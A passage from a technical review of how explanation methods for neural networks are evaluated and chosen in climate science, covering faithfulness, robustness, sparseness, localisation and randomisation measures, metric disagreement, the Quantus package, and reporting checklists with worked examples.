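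The values used to hide the boxes also matter. According to their list of settings, Bommer and colleagues used random numbers between 0 and 1. In standardised temperatures, these average half a standard deviation above normal, so hiding a box usually warms it slightly. For a linear network and a map whose anomalies average zero and are unrelated to the network's slopes, the gradient's expected correlation is then about −0.43, and that of input times gradient is about 0.87. If the random numbers ran from −1 to 1 instead, the gradient's correlation would be about zero, and if they ran from −1 to 0, it would be +0.43. The negative results for sensitivity methods may therefore come partly from the replacement values.

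Scattering random numbers over a temperature map also creates a speckled field that no real atmosphere would produce. ROAD's smoother filling reduces this problem, but the network's output may still change partly because the field is artificial. Higgs and colleagues instead suggest hiding "super-features", which are physically coherent groups such as a continuous region or several variables that change together. A faithfulness test could replace a whole ocean basin with the same basin from another simulated year.

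Another limitation of ROAD in this task is that it records only whether the predicted decade changed, so a shift from the 2060s to the 2070s counts as much as a shift to the 1920s.

### Complexity

Complexity measures leave the input and the network alone and look only at how the scores are distributed over the map. Bommer and colleagues prefer maps in which a few boxes stand out, because they are easier to interpret. Their first measure is the entropy of the map:

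H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = |Φᵢ| / Σ|Φⱼ|

Here pᵢ is the share of the total that box i receives, and a lower score is better. The second, Sparseness, is the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when all boxes have equal scores and close to 1 when one box has nearly all of the total, so a higher value is better.

All methods had low skill on entropy. On Sparseness, attribution methods did better than sensitivity methods, with skills of up to 0.47. Bommer and colleagues attribute the low entropy skill to the variability of climate data, but the logarithm in the formula also contributes. A map that gives equal scores to a tenth of the 13,680 boxes and zero to the rest has an entropy of ln 1,368 ≈ 7.2. A random map's entropy is about 9.3, so the first map's skill is only 0.23. The same map has a Gini index of 0.9, against 1/3 for a random map, which gives it a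 Sparseness skill of 0.85. Sparseness is more useful here because it gives a high skill to a map that is clearly concentrated.

Neither measure depends on location. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, found that complexity measures treated every pixel separately and so ranked methods with compact, readable highlights as especially complex. On a climate map, 100 bright boxes in the eastern Pacific would score the same as 100 bright boxes scattered over the globe. The coherence score that Hui and colleagues used for El Niño comes closer to what a scientist would notice.

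A concise explanation map isn't necessarily more accurate either. Greenhouse warming affects most of the planet, so a network that dates climate maps could reasonably use small pieces of evidence from everywhere. A faithful explanation map of that network would look diffuse and have low skill.

### Localisation

Localisation tests compare the highest scores with a region that the researchers expect to matter. The Top-K measure is

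q = (number of the K highest-scored boxes inside the region) / K

and higher is better. Relevance Rank Accuracy is the same measure with K set to the number of boxes in the region. Bommer and colleagues chose the North Atlantic between 20 and 60°N and 10 and 80°W, which contains the cooling patch.

No method had a Top-K skill above 0.33 on either network. The researchers suggest that the region may have had the wrong size or position. Their choice of K also limits the skill to about 0.4, so 0.33 is fairly close to the maximum. They used the top tenth of all boxes, or 1,368, but the region has only about 600. Even if all of those were in the top tenth, the result would be 600/1,368 ≈ 0.44, and the expected result for a random map is 0.044. Relevance Rank Accuracy has no such limit, and skills were low on that measure too, so many of the highest scores must have been outside the region.

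The choice of region is partly circular, because a method could score lower on this test simply by disagreeing with LRP. Bommer and colleagues took the region from Labe and Barnes, who had identified it with an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions. The same kind of rule had the highest localisation skill on the fully connected network.

The region has some independent support, because the cooling is a recognised feature of climate change. But the cooling could be real without the network using it. The circularity didn't guarantee success, since the same rule had the second-lowest localisation skill on the convolutional network.

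Bommer and colleagues propose that localisation can also be used to check whether a network has learned a known physical feature. A single result can't test both the explanation method and the network, because a low value could come from a poor method or from a network that ignores the region. A scientist could first replace the North Atlantic in many maps with the same region from other decades and see whether the predicted years change. If they do, the region is a suitable target for the localisation test, and it has been chosen without relying on any explanation method.

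### Randomisation

If a map stays the same when the network changes, it can't be describing the network. The Model Parameter Randomisation Test adds noise to the weights of one layer at a time and explains the same input again. Its result is

q = (1/L) × Σₗ ρ(Φ(f), Φ(fₗ))

where L is the number of layers, fₗ is the network with layer l altered, and ρ is the correlation between the two maps. Lower is better. For this test, Bommer and colleagues used a fixed random map as the reference, because a map that never changes is the worst case. Its correlation with itself is 1, so the skill is simply 1 − q.

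The skills ranged from 0.58 to 0.99, which corresponds to average correlations from 0.42 down to 0.01. Sensitivity methods did better than attribution methods. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 did worst, possibly because it ignores negative contributions.

The other measure, Random Logit, leaves the network unchanged and compares the explanation for the predicted decade with the explanation for a randomly chosen decade. Skills ranged from 0.1 to 0.58, with no clear gap between the two families of methods. Bommer and colleagues note that neighbouring decades have similar temperatures, so a network may use much the same evidence for both. A correct explanation for the 2060s should therefore resemble the one for the 2070s, but this resemblance lowers its score. They recommend the measure only for tasks with clearly separate classes.

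A method that output pure noise would pass the Model Parameter Randomisation Test, because each new random map has almost no correlation with the previous one. Gradients can be erratic, so part of the sensitivity methods' lead could come from noise. The developers of Quantus, a software package for evaluating explanations, describe a later variant of the test that averages explanations over noisy copies of the input before comparing them.

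The amount of noise added to the weights also affects how to read the result. If the altered network no longer works, its explanation map should look different. If the network still dates temperature maps correctly, a scientist looking for climate patterns would probably hope that the explanation map stays much the same.

### The convolutional network changes several rankings

The two networks were about equally accurate. The fully connected network assigned 67 percent of the test maps to the right decade, and the convolutional network assigned 71 percent. Bommer and colleagues compared the networks using one measure per property and added composite LRP, which they had not tested separately on the fully connected network.

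| Property and measure | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness (Local Lipschitz Estimate) | All methods close together | Large differences, composite LRP highest |
| Faithfulness (ROAD) | Attribution methods higher | Most attribution methods higher, but not composite LRP |
| Complexity (Sparseness) | Attribution methods higher | Attribution methods slightly higher, except LRP with α = 1, β = 0 |
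| Localisation (Top-K) | LRP with α = 1, β = 0 highest | FusionGrad highest, composite LRP lowest |
| Randomisation (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) | Sensitivity methods higher | Sensitivity methods higher |

Only the broad patterns for faithfulness and randomisation held on both networks. DeepSHAP scored worse on several properties on the convolutional network. Adding noise to the input made the gradient more robust, but adding noise only to the weights made the gradient less robust.

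Composite LRP correlated best with the known contributions in the circles and squares benchmark of Mamalakis and colleagues, but Bommer and colleagues found that its maps were less faithful, though more robust and readable. Both results could be right, since the benchmark rewards evenly spread scores whether or not the network relies on the whole shape. The two studies used different networks, so applying ROAD to the circles and squares network would better test whether this explains the difference.

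The study's error bars reflect differences between the explained maps, not how much the rankings would change if the same network were trained again.

### Faithfulness measures that disagree with one another

Even a single property has no agreed measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three established measures of faithfulness can put the same two explanations in opposite orders. One is infidelity, which takes a step I away from the input and compares the change predicted by the explanation with the actual change:

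INFD = average of (Σ ΦᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Lower infidelity is better. For f = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 3), a step of 0.1 in x₁ changes f by 0.2, and the same step in x₂ changes it by 0.1. The gradient (2, 1) predicts both changes correctly, so its infidelity is 0. Input times gradient, with scores of (2, 3), predicts 0.2 and 0.3. The second prediction is wrong by 0.2, which gives an infidelity of (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.02. The gradient therefore scores better on infidelity, while input times gradient scores better on Faithfulness Correlation.

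If Bommer and colleagues had used infidelity, the sensitivity methods might have ranked as the more faithful family. Infidelity would not have been an unusual choice, since *XAI-Units* (2025), a paper on a benchmark for explanation methods, gives it as its example of a faithfulness measure.

The other two measures that Shanklin and colleagues compare are sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Both apply to a selected group of inputs. Sufficiency keeps only that group and measures how far the output falls, so a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness deletes the group, so a large drop is good. Suppose two neighbouring patches of ocean, x₁ and x₂, carry the same evidence, and a distant patch x₃ adds some more:

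f = 0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 × x₃

At (1, 1, 1) the output is 1. The results for two possible selections are:

| Selected patch | Drop when only this patch remains | Drop when this patch is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Sufficiency ranks x₁ above x₃ because x₁ alone keeps more of the output, while comprehensiveness ranks x₃ higher because x₂ can replace x₁ but no other input can replace x₃. Redundant neighbours like x₁ and x₂ are common in climate data.

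Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is a shared requirement that leaves some choices open: what the explanation claims about the network, which changes to the input would test that claim, and how to combine the results. They apply this to American credit decisions, where lenders must give the main reasons for refusing a loan, but it applies equally to climate maps. For the cold North Atlantic patch, comparing it with a normal state tests a claim about its contribution, while changing it in small steps tests a claim about further cooling.

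Experiments have shown for years that faithfulness measures disagree with one another. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, applied reliability tests from psychology to faithfulness measures for image explanations, and concluded that rankings of methods based on these measures could be untrustworthy. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, found that the measures also disagreed for tabular data.

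*DocXEval* (2026) compared measures on models that read documents. One measure had moderate rank correlations with others, about 0.5 to 0.65, while infidelity and monotonicity did not correlate with the rest. The study also found these two unreliable at telling explanation methods apart, so their disagreement with the rest may come from noise as well as from a different definition of faithfulness.

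### Whether a ranking carries over

The largest of these comparisons is by Klein and colleagues, who tested 17 explanation methods with 20 measures on images and three-dimensional data, in 7,560 combinations. For each method, they checked whether the ranks it received from measures of the same property agreed more than expected by chance. The ranks did so in a large majority of the image cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP, but in only about 27 percent for input times gradient and occlusion. The overall level of disagreement hardly depended on the network design or the dataset.

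An average rank can hide disagreement between measures. A method that comes first on one measure and seventeenth on another has an average rank of 9, the same as a method that comes ninth on both. Klein and colleagues therefore report the spread of the ranks beside the average. GradientSHAP performed best overall in their tests, but the tests did not include climate data, and the test images contain objects with clear edges, which temperature maps lack.

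Rankings of networks can change with the explanation method too. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to recognise lung diseases in X-rays. They measured how much the areas highlighted before the last stage of training overlapped with those highlighted after it, using 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times. An overlap of 1 means the areas were identical.

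| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both build their maps from a late layer of a convolutional network. InceptionV3 looks most stable with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks changed places, and ResNet50V2 was last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call the result a reversal. They measured stability during training, which differs from stability under noise in the input. Still, their result is a reason not to call a network's explanations stable after using only one method. They also cite work by Duan and colleagues in which the order of eight attribution methods varied markedly between networks and datasets.

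For climate science, the comparison by Bommer and colleagues is more direct evidence, because it changed the network while keeping the data and the task the same. Rankings for three of the five properties depended on the network, so a scientist with a new network can't safely take those rankings from the published study.

### What the scores are good for

The measures can still expose clear failures, especially when a scientist uses several together. Three useless methods illustrate this, with approximate skills:

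| Useless method | Robustness | Sparseness | Randomisation | Faithfulness Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same random map every time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A new random map every time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The same single bright box every time | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each of them scores perfectly on at least one property, and the single bright box does so on two, but comparing all four columns would rule them all out. A scientist who chose a method for its robustness alone could end up with a map unrelated to the network.

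Scores are also fairer when the methods are meant to measure the same thing. LRP with the z-rule and LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 are both meant to divide a prediction into contributions, and the z-rule was more faithful. Mamalakis and colleagues also favoured the z-rule in a quite different test, where the true contributions were known. The gradient's low faithfulness skill is much weaker evidence against it, because the gradient is not meant to measure contributions.

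Attribution methods scored higher on the chosen faithfulness measures, but sensitivity methods responded more strongly to changes in the network. Bommer and colleagues base a procedure for selecting a method on such results, but they also recommend adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad to see other aspects of a prediction. Sarpong and Commey similarly advise against treating any one measure as authoritative.

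Researchers have tried to evaluate the measures themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines diagnosticity as the probability that a measure prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

D = P(measure prefers u over v | u is more faithful than v)

Diagnosticity requires pairs in which the better explanation is already known. In the study, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the worse explanation in each pair is random. Diagnosticity can therefore identify measures that fail to score random explanations as worse, but it helps little in choosing between two measures that both pass this test and rank Integrated Gradients and the gradient differently. The skill score has the same limit because it also uses a random map for comparison.

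### Quantus and the convenience of a score

Bommer and colleagues calculated their results with Quantus, a free Python package. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023) counted 27 evaluation measures in the package and only one or two in each of three other libraries. The package now has more than 35. They cover the five properties above and a sixth group that tests axioms, such as whether the scores add up to the right total. Once the network, data and explanations are loaded, a user can run a measure with one line of code.

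Several of the package's developers also worked on the climate study. *Quantus x Climate*, a tutorial for climate scientists by Bommer, Hedström and colleagues, uses the decade task to teach participants how to compare five explanation methods. Shared code such as this package makes evaluations easier to repeat.

It also moves the problem of convenience from choosing a method to choosing a score. Klein and colleagues deliberately used measures that common software libraries include. This is a reasonable way to find established measures, but a measure that nobody has packaged is then unlikely to be compared, however well it suits the question. Default settings can also decide a ranking. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on a measure's settings, and Bommer and colleagues kept the package's defaults for every setting they did not list.

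The Quantus paper acknowledges further risks. The original inventors of the measures have not verified the package's versions, and a measure may not capture the quality it is named after. The paper's example is the use of entropy to measure complexity. Entropy is the measure that gives a skill of only 0.23 to a map with nine tenths of the world blank. The package also includes infidelity, which defines faithfulness differently, so a climate scientist who has calculated Faithfulness Correlation could check with little extra work whether the ranking of methods stays the same under both definitions.

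## Procedures for selecting and reporting a method

Someone has to decide which properties matter before scores can help select an explanation method. Bommer and colleagues propose choosing the properties the task requires, calculating skill scores for several methods, and then ranking the methods. Other researchers have written checklists for reporting explanations or proposed a test of whether two maps really conflict. The two maps of the year 2068 are a good case for comparing these proposals, because a scientist who has both still can't tell whether the cold patch in the North Atlantic counted for or against the predicted decade.

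### Scoring and ranking the candidates

The properties an explanation method needs depend on the network and the question. Randomisation is essential if researchers have built physical knowledge into the network, because the weights then have a meaning and the explanation should change when someone scrambles them. Localisation matters less if nobody can name the expected region beforehand.

For the decade task, Bommer and colleagues wanted a method that was faithful, robust to differences between simulations and sensitive to changes in the weights, and that highlighted a few clear features. They compared nine methods on the fully connected network. The methods differed little in robustness. LRP with the z-rule, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP were the most faithful, but DeepSHAP was slightly worse than the others on robustness and randomisation. They chose LRP with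 the z-rule.

They also conclude that input times gradient and Integrated Gradients are suitable. The three methods' similar scores are unsurprising, because LRP with the z-rule is almost the same calculation as input times gradient in a ReLU network, and all three measure contributions relative to a zero field. The procedure therefore selected a group of related methods, and the choice among them was close to arbitrary. Similar average scores don't guarantee that the three methods assign the same sign to the North Atlantic.

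LRP with the z-rule did poorly on randomisation, one of the four requirements. Bommer and colleagues therefore advise also running a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad, which does well on randomisation and may show other aspects of the prediction. This is sensible, but no single method met all the requirements.

The procedure has no rule for weighing one property against another. Suppose method A has a skill of 0.6 for both faithfulness and randomisation, while method B has 0.3 for faithfulness and 0.95 for randomisation. With equal weights, B has the higher average, 0.625 to 0.6. If faithfulness counts double, A has the higher average, 0.6 to 0.52. Two scientists who obtain the same scores but weight them differently could therefore choose methods from different families.

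A measure can also fail to assess the property it is meant to capture. Bommer and colleagues wanted robustness across simulations, but they measured it by adding a little random noise to one map. Two simulations of the same year differ by more than that, in whole weather patterns. Explaining that year in all 40 simulations would be a closer test, although some differences between the explanations would reflect real differences between the simulations.

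After choosing LRP with the z-rule, they read its 2068 map as evidence that the network depends heavily on the North Atlantic and its cold patch. The scores support a general preference for the method, but they are averages over 50 maps and can't establish the sign of one region's relevance in one year. The conflicting map came from DeepSHAP, which scored only slightly worse. A scientist can use the procedure to choose which map to publish, but it doesn't explain why the two differ.

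### Testing whether two methods really disagree

Sarpong and Commey propose four steps for investigating such a conflict:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as single grid boxes.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent inputs.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a more expensive run.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps don't account for the difference.

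The first step could matter for the 2068 maps. A classification network calculates a raw score for each decade, then converts the scores into probabilities, and software may explain either. Suppose there are only two decades, and a colder North Atlantic raises the raw score of the 2060s from 2 to 3 and that of the 2070s from 1 to 4. The probability of the 2060s falls from 73 to 27 percent even though its raw score rises. The North Atlantic would therefore be red on a map of the raw score but blue on a map of the probability.

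If both methods explained the same output, the scientist would compare the baselines next. Both used zeros, so the baselines would not explain the conflict. Third, she could divide the world into ten regions, calculate exact Shapley values for them and check whether DeepSHAP's regional totals match them.

Two methods can pass the first three steps and still give different results without either being wrong. For example, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values differ on min(x₁, x₂) because Integrated Gradients moves the inputs together, while Shapley values are computed by switching them one at a time. The test takes little effort and would prevent many false alarms, but it doesn't determine which method to use.

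### Checklists for authors and reviewers

Sarpong and Commey also drew up a ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution methods. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The table shows how they fill it in for Integrated Gradients on a network that classifies photographs.

| What to report | Their example |
|---|---|
| Network and the output explained | ResNet-50, raw score of the predicted class |
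| What counts as an input, and any processing before display | Single pixels |
| Baseline | A heavily blurred copy of the photograph |
| Meaning of an absent input | It takes its baseline value |
| Path or sampling plan | Straight line, 200 steps |
| Axioms the method satisfies | Completeness and five others |
| Approximation error and random seeds | Error below 1 percent compared with 2,000 steps |
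| Result of a randomisation test | Passed |
| Measures of faithfulness and stability | One of each, with its value |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Flat stretches of the function, unrealistic half-blurred images |

Climate papers would gain most from stating the baseline and how the explanation maps were processed. If authors standardise their data, the average they subtract becomes the baseline for input times gradient, so readers need to know which years it covers. Readers also need to know whether the authors removed signs, rescaled each map or hid weak scores before averaging, since a composite map may not show these steps.

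The checklist doesn't require authors to retrain the network, although Krell and colleagues found that equally designed networks can have very different explanations. It also doesn't require them to list the methods they tried and dropped. Authors can choose the faithfulness measure too, and infidelity gives a better score to the gradient in cases where Faithfulness Correlation gives a better score to input times gradient. A paper could therefore complete all ten items and still present only the most favourable result.

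Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote a shorter checklist, intended for research papers about explanation methods. It has five criteria:

- The paper defines precisely what the explanation is for.
- An experiment could prove its claims wrong.
- It tests faithfulness in a way that fits the stated purpose, and doesn't treat a convincing picture as proof.
- It describes a concrete use.
- It evaluates the explanation in that use, with the people concerned.

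Few papers would meet all five. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers proposed a new method, 56 percent tested faithfulness, and only 11 percent formally defined an objective. User studies also appeared in 11 percent, and some papers may have done both. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers and agreed with 88 percent of them, so the figures are approximate.

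The most useful criterion for a climate paper is that an experiment could prove its claim wrong. Suppose the claim is that the cold patch raised the network's probability for the 2060s compared with average conditions. Researchers can replace the patch with average temperatures and run the network again. If the probability doesn't fall, the claim is wrong. This test would help settle the 2068 conflict more directly than a ranking of methods.

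### Starting from the question

Higgs and colleagues close their review with six recommendations for regression problems in Earth science. The last is to define the question before choosing a method. For example, a forecaster may want to know why a network produced one unusual forecast, while a developer wants to know whether the network has learned realistic sensitivities in all conditions.

In the 2068 case, a scientist needs an attribution method to find out whether the patch raised the output compared with an average climate, and the gradient to find out whether further cooling would raise it. Choosing between these questions rules out whole families of methods before the scientist calculates any scores. Bommer and colleagues' requirement of faithfulness partly makes this choice, because their measures of faithfulness favour methods that estimate contributions.

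The other recommendations concern how to use and read a method:

- Don't carry habits of interpretation over from classification.
- Choose a physically meaningful baseline and report it.
- Explain inputs that resemble the training data, and group correlated ones.
- Justify any averaging, grouping or removal of signs.
- Don't take accurate predictions as evidence that the network has learned the physics.

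Higgs and colleagues advise against the LRP rule with α = 1 and β = 0 when the sign matters. They accept its use by Hilburn and colleagues, whose network turned satellite and lightning data into artificial radar images, because that output could not be negative and the researchers cared mainly about extreme values. A methods section should give this kind of reason instead of citing an earlier paper that used the same rule.

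The warning about accuracy also applies to a common check on explanations, retraining the network on only the most relevant inputs. Kim and colleagues used LRP on a network that predicted air pollution and found that a few inputs received about 80 percent of the relevance. When they retrained the network on those inputs alone, it lost no significant accuracy. Higgs and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the explanation physically realistic, because the remaining inputs may be correlated with those removed.

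The recommendation about familiar inputs conflicts with the results for the decade task. Higgs and colleagues advise against applying Integrated Gradients or the usual forms of SHAP unmodified to many strongly correlated inputs, because both evaluate the network on unrealistic states. Almost every climate map has many strongly correlated inputs, yet Integrated Gradients ranked near the top in the comparison by Bommer and colleagues. Its high faithfulness skill doesn't rule out the problem, because one of the faithfulness tests also used unrealistic maps. But Higgs and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured how much such states distort explanations of realistic Earth system models, so their advice is a reasonable precaution rather than a proven reason to reject the method.

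### Using several methods together

A scientist who doesn't trust any single method can run several and keep only the findings they agree on. Higgs and colleagues recommend using evidence from several methods when there is no physical reference to check an explanation against, and cite the rainfall study by Ham and colleagues. Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share a formula or a baseline, because they are then less likely to disagree.

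A majority vote among methods can also give the wrong answer when several of them are related. For the function 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) at x = 1, the input contributes +1 compared with zero, and Integrated Gradients gives that score. The gradient, input times gradient, and LRP with the z-rule (if the constant takes its share of the relevance) all give −1, because all three depend on the slope at x = 1. If the scientist wants the input's contribution, a vote among these four methods gives the wrong answer by three to one.

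Keeping only the findings that methods share can also discard correct ones. For f = x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), the gradient is (1, −1) and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 1). The methods agree only about the first input, so a scientist would drop the second. Yet both scores for the second input are correct, since f falls by 1 for each unit increase in x₂, and moving x₂ from 0 to −1 raises f by 1.

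Averaging the two maps gives (1, 0). This makes the second input seem irrelevant, although each method gives it a score equal in magnitude to the first input's. An average also requires a common scale, since a gradient is in units of output per unit of input and a contribution is in units of output. Dividing each map by its highest score makes the numbers comparable, but the average still doesn't correspond to any question about the network.

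Averaging makes more sense within one method. If ten networks have the same design and each is explained by Integrated Gradients with the same baseline, the average map is exactly the explanation of their average prediction, because the slope of an average is the average of the slopes. The scientist should still show the spread, since five scores of +3 and five of −3 average to zero.

Researchers may learn the most by combining methods chosen because they differ. They can report an attribution map and a gradient map as answers to separate questions, instead of counting how many methods agree. Where the two maps have opposite signs, the network's response may be nonlinear.

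### Fixing the method before seeing a map

Researchers who can choose freely among explanation methods can more easily find a result they want. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou describe how a company could change the method, change its settings, or rerun a method that involves randomness until it gets an explanation it likes, with each explanation still technically correct. They propose that society agree on a method for each use, with independent audits, and that companies disclose their methods and settings in the meantime.

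A scientist can favor the result she hoped for when choosing a method, without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose three methods each give a region a positive or negative score with equal probability, independently of one another. The chance that at least one gives the sign she hoped for is 7/8. If she chooses one method beforehand, the chance is 1/2, and if she requires all three to give that sign, it is 1/8. Real methods are neither random nor independent, but looking for the hoped-for sign in any of several methods is still a weaker test than choosing one beforehand or requiring all of them to agree.

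She would fix the choice in advance by writing down the question, the method, the baseline, the region and the result that would count against her claim. She could combine this plan with the procedure of Bommer and colleagues by first scoring the methods on other years, without looking at the maps for the year she is studying.

Choosing an explanation method in advance prevents selective reporting. The main objection is that the scientist may commit herself to a method that fails on her network. LRP with the z-rule, for instance, worked well on the shallow ocean benchmark but gave noisy maps for the deeper atmospheric-river network. She can reduce this risk by testing the method on a trial network. Her plan can also allow a change of method, provided the paper reports both results.

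### Models that scientists can read directly

Another remedy is to avoid post hoc methods by using a readable model such as a linear regression. *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate* (2024) notes that understanding often matters more than predictive performance in climate physics, which makes readable models particularly appealing there. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer readable models where feasible.

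Nonlinear models can also be readable. Higgs and colleagues describe a scheme by Horinouchi and colleagues that predicts whether a tropical cyclone will strengthen rapidly. It counts how many of twelve measurements, such as environmental conditions and the state of the storm, fall within favourable ranges learned from data. A forecaster can see at once which measurements contributed, but Higgs and colleagues doubt that such schemes would work with many more inputs or complex interactions.

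A readable model may miss what the network has learned. On the ocean benchmark, linear regression was much less accurate than the network, so its weights exactly described a model that predicted poorly. A regression can also divide its weight among correlated inputs as arbitrarily as a network can.

O'Loughlin and colleagues recommend a middle course, building networks from parts whose roles scientists understand. They distinguish three kinds of understanding. Instrumental understanding is knowing that a model performs well. Statistical understanding, which post hoc methods provide, is knowing how the model's inputs relate to its outputs. Component-level understanding is knowing which part of the model is responsible for a success or failure.

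Their example from physical climate modelling is a 1995 study by Gleckler and colleagues. Several atmospheric models implied that the ocean carried heat partly in the wrong direction, northward in the Southern Hemisphere. The researchers suspected the clouds. When they replaced the models' cloud effects on radiation with observed ones, the heat transport turned towards the pole, which showed that the simulated cloud effects were at fault.

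Something similar is possible with neural networks. One weather network could only be used for forecasts of less than ten days because it became unstable in longer ones. Its developers suspected the Fourier transform, a component that breaks a map into waves, because it treated the globe as a flat grid. They replaced it with a version for spheres, and the new network, SFNO, stayed stable for up to a year. O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that explanation maps would have helped little, because the maps relate inputs to outputs and the fault was in the network's design.

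But understanding a component doesn't show which inputs matter. The spherical transform fixed SFNO's instability, but Baño-Medina and colleagues still found a physically unexplained dependence on high-altitude humidity in its forecast of the storm Xynthia. A network with a layer that conserves energy may likewise rely on the wrong part of the ocean.

O'Loughlin and colleagues argue that evaluation scores complement component-level understanding but do not replace it. The scores describe how an explanation method responds to changes in its inputs, so they add a second layer of statistical understanding. But even a scientist who understands the network's parts thoroughly still needs an explanation method or an experiment to learn which region mattered.

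A practical compromise is to fit a readable model first. If it predicts about as well as the network, the scientist can use it and avoid choosing an explanation method. If the network predicts much better, the gap in accuracy shows how much the readable model misses.

### One selection from question to claim

Suppose a scientist asks which regions made this year warmer than the pre-industrial climate. If she means the question literally, she can answer it without a neural network. The global average temperature is an average over area, so a region that covers 5 percent of the planet and warmed by 2 °C contributed 0.1 °C to the global increase.

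The network of Mamalakis and colleagues, which estimated the global average across 80 simulations, has to identify which temperatures in one year's map are reliable signs of a changed climate. It therefore suits a different question, namely which regions' temperatures made it estimate a warmer climate for 2022 than for 1850–1880. The high latitudes, for example, warmed a great deal, which adds to the literal answer, but they contributed almost nothing to the network's estimate.

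**Method family.** She wants to know how much each region contributed to a difference, so she needs an attribution method whose scores add up to that difference. This rules out the gradient, which describes the effect of a little more warming. LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 is also unsuitable because some regions may have lowered the estimate. Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP remain. Since the task is nearly linear, she should also fit a linear regression and use it if it is about as accurate. In the regression, each region's contribution is its weights times its temperature differences.

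The question determines the baseline, which is the average map of 1850–1880. The network's output is 14.1 °C for this baseline and 15.4 °C for 2022, so the scores must add up to 1.3 °C. Higgs and colleagues prefer realistic states, but an average over many years is smoother than any real year. She can therefore repeat the calculation with each of the 31 years as the baseline, average the scores, and compare them with the original ones. If they differ noticeably, the smoothness of the baseline is affecting the answer.

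The researcher chooses about ten regions before looking at the map and adds up the scores within each. This reduces the effect of correlated neighbours and gives her a definite claim to test.

**Checks.** Suppose the North Pacific gets a score of +0.2 °C, an invented figure. She then makes four checks:

- All the regions' scores should add up to 1.3 °C, apart from a small numerical error.
- When she replaces the North Pacific in the 2022 map with its 1850–1880 temperatures, the estimate should fall from 15.4 to about 15.2 °C. A clearly different result would point to interactions with other regions or to an unrealistic edge around the replaced area.
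- Exact Shapley values for ten regions need only 1,024 predictions and should give a similar score.
- Ten retrained networks should mostly agree on the sign, and she decides beforehand how many have to.

DeepSHAP with the same baseline is a convenient extra check, but Mamalakis and colleagues found that it gave almost the same maps as Integrated Gradients on this task, so agreement between the two would mainly help to rule out a programming error. Replacing the region and retraining the network are stronger tests, because the results of either could contradict the claim.

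If the checks succeed, she can write, "In networks trained on CESM2 simulations, North Pacific temperatures in the simulated year 2022 raised the estimated global average by about 0.2 °C compared with 1850–1880." In the methods section, she would add the explanation method, the number of networks and the spread of their scores. To make a claim about the real 2022, she would need the observed temperature map as input and evidence that the networks work on observations.

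Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of statement that have appeared in published papers and that attribution scores don't support without strong further assumptions. Here they would read:

- "The North Pacific caused 0.2 °C of the warming." The score describes the network's estimate, and a cause elsewhere could have warmed the North Pacific.
- "One more degree in the North Pacific would add 0.2 °C." The score covers the whole change since 1850–1880, while the effect of another degree depends on the slope at the present temperature.
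- "The North Pacific matters more to climate change than the Southern Ocean." A higher score may only mean that the network found temperatures there more reliable.

### Whether procedures make conclusions more consistent

None of the works proposing these procedures reports a trial in which scientists who followed one reached more consistent conclusions than those who did not. Bommer and colleagues demonstrate their procedure on one task, and Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with two short examples. Higgs and colleagues base their recommendations on the Lorenz system and a review of published studies. The case for the procedures therefore depends on the errors they could prevent.

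A trial would be straightforward to design. Organisers could give 20 research teams the same trained network, data and question, such as whether the North Atlantic raised the prediction for 2068. Half the teams would follow a procedure and half would work as usual, and the organisers would compare how often teams in each group reached the same answer. The trial could be part of the machine learning intercomparison project that O'Loughlin and colleagues suggest, which is based on projects where climate centres run the same experiments on different physical models.

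Agreement between teams would be a poor measure of success on its own, because a rule that everyone must use the gradient would produce perfect agreement even on questions about contributions, for which the gradient is the wrong method. The trial would also need networks for which the organisers know the right answer, such as small ones built by hand, so that they could check whether a procedure made the teams more accurate as well as more consistent.
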